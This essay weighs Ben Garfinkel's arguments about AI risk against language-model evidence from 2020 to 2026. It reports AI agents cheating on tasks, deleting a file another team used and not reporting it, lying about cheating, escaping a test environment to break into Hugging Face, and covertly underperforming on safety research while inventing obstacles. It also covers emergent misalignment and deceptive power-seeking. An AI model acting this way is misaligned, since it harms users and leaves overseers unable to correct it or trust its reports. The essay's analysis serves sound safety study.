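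Garfinkel and the two commenters also discussed the intelligence explosion, the main reason for expecting a sudden jump. Garfinkel thought the idea of a machine repeatedly improving itself fit awkwardly with realistic machine learning. The second commenter replied that researchers had been using reinforcement learning to design neural networks since at least 2016, and that a future version of this might run in a loop. This was a fair reply to Garfinkel's point, but the commenter gave no reason to think the loop would be fast.

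### Entanglement as worse news

Another commenter was not persuaded that goals and capabilities are necessarily connected, but argued that a connection could be even worse for humanity. In the classic argument, disaster happens if people can't work out the right goals to give an AI. If goals and capabilities are connected, people might know which goals they want and still be unable to build a capable system that has them. For example, the only training methods that produce excellent long-term planners might also produce agents that value power.

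There would then be a different kind of deadline, because people could still learn to build powerful systems before they learned to build safe ones. Humanity could decide not to build the unsafe systems, but the commenter thought it might be hard for everyone to keep to that decision.

Garfinkel accepted the point but was not very worried, partly because he expected better methods to replace hand-coded rewards in time. If progress was gradual enough, he found it hard to imagine anyone building a world-destroying paperclip maximiser before people could use reward modelling at least fairly well. And if people still had only hand-coded rewards, he did not expect much of a coordination problem, since nobody normally has an incentive to destroy themselves knowingly.

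That left him with two main ways that a failure to move beyond hand-coded rewards could lead to extinction. In the first, states build something like a paperclip maximiser as a doomsday machine, to deter attack, and then use it by accident or on purpose. He thought this unlikely because a state that used such a weapon might be less likely to survive than one that used nuclear or biological weapons. States would also struggle to convince an enemy that an untested system could do so much damage. They would probably be slow to adopt the deterrent, which might be extremely expensive, and the history of nuclear weapons suggests that the chance of use in any given year is low.

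In his other scenario, the technology spreads until a group that wants to destroy humanity can obtain it. Garfinkel considered this unlikely too, because very few people want to destroy the world, the first such systems would probably require large amounts of computing power and many skilled engineers, and states would have unusually strong reasons to keep these resources away from apocalyptic groups. He acknowledged that the argument about resources holds only for an initial period. It weakens as the technology gets cheaper.

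Garfinkel's reply is convincing about hand-coded rewards, but the commenter's worry was broader. Learning from human preferences is also a development process with constraints, and it might reliably produce capable systems whose goals are slightly wrong in a way that matters. Building such a system would not look obviously bad to a sane developer, and a group that saw the danger would have to persuade competitors who did not. Garfinkel's argument would then depend again on people noticing the problem in time.

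### Harm that pays

The bottleneck claim also depends on developers wanting to fix flaws in a system's goal. Developers of a house-cleaning robot do want this, because the customer who buys the robot also owns the furniture it could damage. One commenter considered Garfinkel's argument a great improvement on the usual case against worrying about AI safety, but thought that most of the tasks AI companies work on would be different. A system that recommends videos, places advertisements or trades shares can earn its company more by disregarding the interests of users or other investors. The company then has little reason to teach the system to respect those interests, even if it knows how.

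The commenter asked whether people concerned about AI should therefore do legal and political work to strengthen the position of those who bear the harm. Garfinkel did not reply in the thread. He had acknowledged there that a feed algorithm might cause addiction or polarisation, so he did not think commercial incentives would prevent every kind of harm. His argument was mainly about extinction, which would be bad for the company too.

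In reply to a separate question about careers, Garfinkel wrote that he expected governments to become much more active if failures of safety or alignment became increasingly damaging. Regulation could give companies the incentive that their customers do not. But gradual progress, on which his other replies rely heavily, helps less here, because a company may recognize and understand the harm early and still profit from it until someone forces it to stop.

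## Evidence from language models, 2020 to 2026

In June 2020, a month before Garfinkel's question-and-answer thread, OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text. The commenter who thought entanglement might be worse news for humanity brought up GPT-3 as a counterexample. It had picked up a wide range of abilities, and people were only then working out how to get it to do particular jobs. Its capabilities seemed to have come first and its goals later, rather than both coming from a single process.

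Garfinkel was not sure he had understood the point. He replied that GPT-3's goal, if it has one, is to produce text that would not be surprising to find on the internet, and that the same training gave it both this goal and the skill to achieve it. A version that wrote better-than-human novels would need a different goal as well as different abilities. Nobody can write a formula for the quality of a novel, so building it would probably also take progress on alignment techniques.

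The reply is right about GPT-3 as OpenAI first trained it. But producing plausible text is an unusually broad goal, because text includes translations, computer programs and legal advice. Someone who wants a translator can start with a system that already translates, and only has to get it to translate when asked. An agent that has learned to win at Dota 2 doesn't have a similar range of abilities that people could use for other purposes.

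Another participant in the thread guessed that GPT-3 could discuss human values as well as it could discuss any other topic, and linked to a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The writer who started that discussion argued that alignment would soon limit the usefulness of language models. Developers could make GPT-3 more capable by using a larger model and more data, but they had no equally clear way to make it attempt the task a user had in mind. Users had to write an opening that a human author would plausibly have continued with the answer they wanted.

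This is very close to Garfinkel's bottleneck claim. But the writer also distinguished alignment, which was mainly about the prompt, from capability, which was mainly about the model, so one can evidently believe in the bottleneck without believing in entanglement. A critic in the same discussion thought OpenAI could solve the problem by spending a few months on letting users supply examples and feedback. The writer answered that a model may contain knowledge of human values without anybody knowing how to point to it.

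### Pretraining and human feedback

If process orthogonality holds for language models, developers should be able to train abilities in one stage and goals in another, then redo the goal training without much effect on abilities. If Garfinkel is right, training meant to change either abilities or goals should often change both. The researchers whose results bear on this were not testing his argument and do not discuss it, so applying their results to it is an inference.

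In the first stage, pretraining, the model goes through a huge amount of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, so the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent and 4.6 for a probability of 1 percent. The training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

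Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an influential second stage in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings. A one-point difference between two answers' scores means a predicted chance of about 73 percent that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring one. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

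This looks more like process orthogonality than any of Garfinkel's own examples did. The final stage for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3 (60 units against 3,640). Developers can also start again from the same pretrained model and give it different feedback.

Skill and goal are less separate in newer models. Developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result. This makes a model more capable and also trains it to pass the check, so its skill and its goal develop together, much as in the house-cleaning robot.

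Even a small later stage of training can have effects that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost none. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the change.

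Other researchers have found the same effect in several families of models trained on bad medical or risky financial advice, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). A similar problem may arise without developers intending it. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), describes an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

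These results support entanglement, because training on a narrow skill changed what the models seemed to be trying to do in general. However, 6,000 examples are a tiny amount of training compared with what gave GPT-4o its abilities. If so little training can shift a model's apparent goals so far, goals are in one sense quite easy to change after the model has the capability. It seems hard, though, to change only the part one meant to change.

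Pretraining also affects what later training can do. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity as they read test questions, before any narrow training. This activity helped predict how aligned the models' answers to the same questions would be afterwards. One possible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and that later training makes some of them more likely to appear. In that case, developers are mostly choosing among goals already supplied by the pretraining text, rather than creating one from scratch.

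### Does better alignment make models more useful?

If the bottleneck claim is right, alignment techniques should determine whether people want a system. The claim would be doubtful if developers could sell powerful systems whose goals were plainly wrong.

InstructGPT is good evidence for the claim. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time. In the raters' view, then, human feedback improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did, as the LessWrong writer might have expected. The critic who thought OpenAI could fix the problem with examples and feedback was also partly right.

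But the raters mostly judged whether the model did what the user wanted. When the researchers explicitly told the models to produce toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's. A technique that makes a model more obedient makes it more useful to nearly everyone, including people who want to do harm. OpenAI also sold access to GPT-3 before InstructGPT existed, so poor alignment had made GPT-3 less valuable but hadn't kept it off the market.

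Garfinkel described a similar case in Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, an interview from soon after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in early 2023. He thought competition over search engines had led Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company) to move faster than they otherwise would have, although their chatbots still frequently made things up. He thought this was probably harmful to society, though not on a large scale.

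Newer systems act on their own for longer, which should make their goals matter more to customers. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each one five times. In one example, an agent doing office work made the same kind of mistake as the house-cleaning robot. It was supposed to free up storage space, but it deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

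OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of test runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. All five models have been released. Two companies therefore offer agents that cheated in more than half of their test runs, which would be hard to explain if an agent had to have decent goals to be sold.

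The low rates still give Garfinkel's argument some support. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, had the seven lowest cheating rates, so building a very capable agent evidently doesn't require tolerating a lot of cheating. It is less clear that customers forced the improvement, since the agents that cheat most are on the market too. These agents may be in what Garfinkel called the unhappy valley, although cheating on office tasks is far less serious than the kind of danger he had in mind.

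### Do developers notice bad goals in time?

Garfinkel expected people to see failed or harmless deceptions before any catastrophic ones. This is reassuring only if the failures appear while systems are still fairly weak, somebody notices them, and the remedy works outside the test as well as in it.

The early failures have appeared. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) describes another British evaluation, in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Some failures have also affected outsiders. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and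 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

None of this was catastrophic, and people could still retrain or withdraw the models. The classic scenario, taken literally, implies that the first clear sign of a bad goal would come too late, so this evidence supports Garfinkel's prediction.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported a less encouraging finding, that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when it was presented as capabilities research. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work,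 and said that in many such cases an open refusal would arguably have been right.

Garfinkel said on Hear This Idea that people underrate the chance of a period in which AI systems hide bad goals but cannot yet do anything disastrous. People would be on guard, and could ask older systems how to deal with a newer one that misbehaved, until they had worked out how to build systems that don't deceive. The failures of 2026 are compatible with this view. But the older systems' advice is useful only if they are honest, and most of the models in the British cheating test were not honest about their own conduct.

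### Garfinkel's views after 2020

In 2021 Garfinkel reviewed a draft report in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk that AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith posted the reviews that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Reviewers answered Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which covered the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the earlier steps were true.

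| Step, by 2070 | Garfinkel | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable systems that plan and understand power | 30% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 15% | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 30% | 40% |
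| This is an existential catastrophe | 75% | 95% |
| All six steps | 0.4% | 5% |

Garfinkel said the most important disagreement was over the third step. He found it easy to imagine a system that had a faulty goal but did not seek power. His example was a system trained never to hurt anyone and never to use fire exits. The training area has only one fire exit, so the system learns to avoid only that door. It later walks through other fire exits but is still not violent.

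The results on emergent misalignment weaken this example, because a narrow fault in how a model wrote code spread to what it said about harming people. They don't refute it, because Betley and colleagues trained their model to do something bad, whereas Garfinkel imagined trainers who consistently penalised violence and anything close to it.

He also argued that a system could hardly learn to conquer the world in small steps without first making obviously incompetent attempts, which people would notice and penalise. Carlsmith replied that he was more worried about a system that behaves well because it plans to seize power later. By rewarding the good behaviour, training would strengthen the bad reasoning behind it.

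Garfinkel accepted that planning might make a large difference, because people may never see a system's incompetent attempts if it tries them out in an internal simulation they can't read. He was unsure whether powerful planning would emerge without engineers building it in, and suggested that the most relevant evidence would be models that did dramatically better when given more time to think. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, and these models do much better with more time. By his test, the case that worried him most has become more realistic, although people can read at least some of the reasoning.

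In the Hear This Idea interview, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century in the "low to mid single digits" of percent, up from 0.1 to 1 percent in 2020. He said his method was not solid enough for the exact period to matter much. Part of the increase could reflect faster progress, though he did not give this explanation himself. His other answers from 2021 imply about 1.7 percent if one treats the first two steps in the table as certain.

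Garfinkel said that the arguments for a high risk still had gaps, and that more scrutiny would probably make people less worried. But he thought there was perhaps a 10 percent chance that someone would fill the gaps and the arguments would turn out to be very strong. He does not seem to have published a newer estimate.

His opinion of the classic arguments had changed much less. He still accepted the orthogonality thesis and thought there was a large gap between how most possible systems would behave and how the systems people build will behave. He illustrated the gap with a toy train that people teach to stop just before a fork in the track. Adding a million more forks beyond that point would greatly increase the number of places the train could reach if it kept going, but would not make it harder to teach the train to stop.

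He also thought people underrated the possibility that human feedback would simply work. Evolution often punished violence but sometimes rewarded it, and most people still have a strong aversion to killing, even when it would be useful to them. Trainers could penalise violence much more consistently. But he thought evolution also gave reason for concern, because it produced some people without this aversion, and others who care about digital minds in distant galaxies, which nobody would have predicted from what it rewarded. He strongly advised against going ahead on the assumption that feedback would be enough.

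In one part of the interview, Garfinkel sounds closer to the deadline picture than in anything he had said in 2020. He thought the outcome might depend on whether people developed good methods for making systems safe, or for recognising unsafe ones, before somebody released a dangerous system by mistake. How much time they had would depend partly on how much companies and states rushed. He found it hard to imagine a company knowingly accepting a 50 percent chance of disaster, but much easier to imagine one ignoring a speculative 0.25 percent risk.
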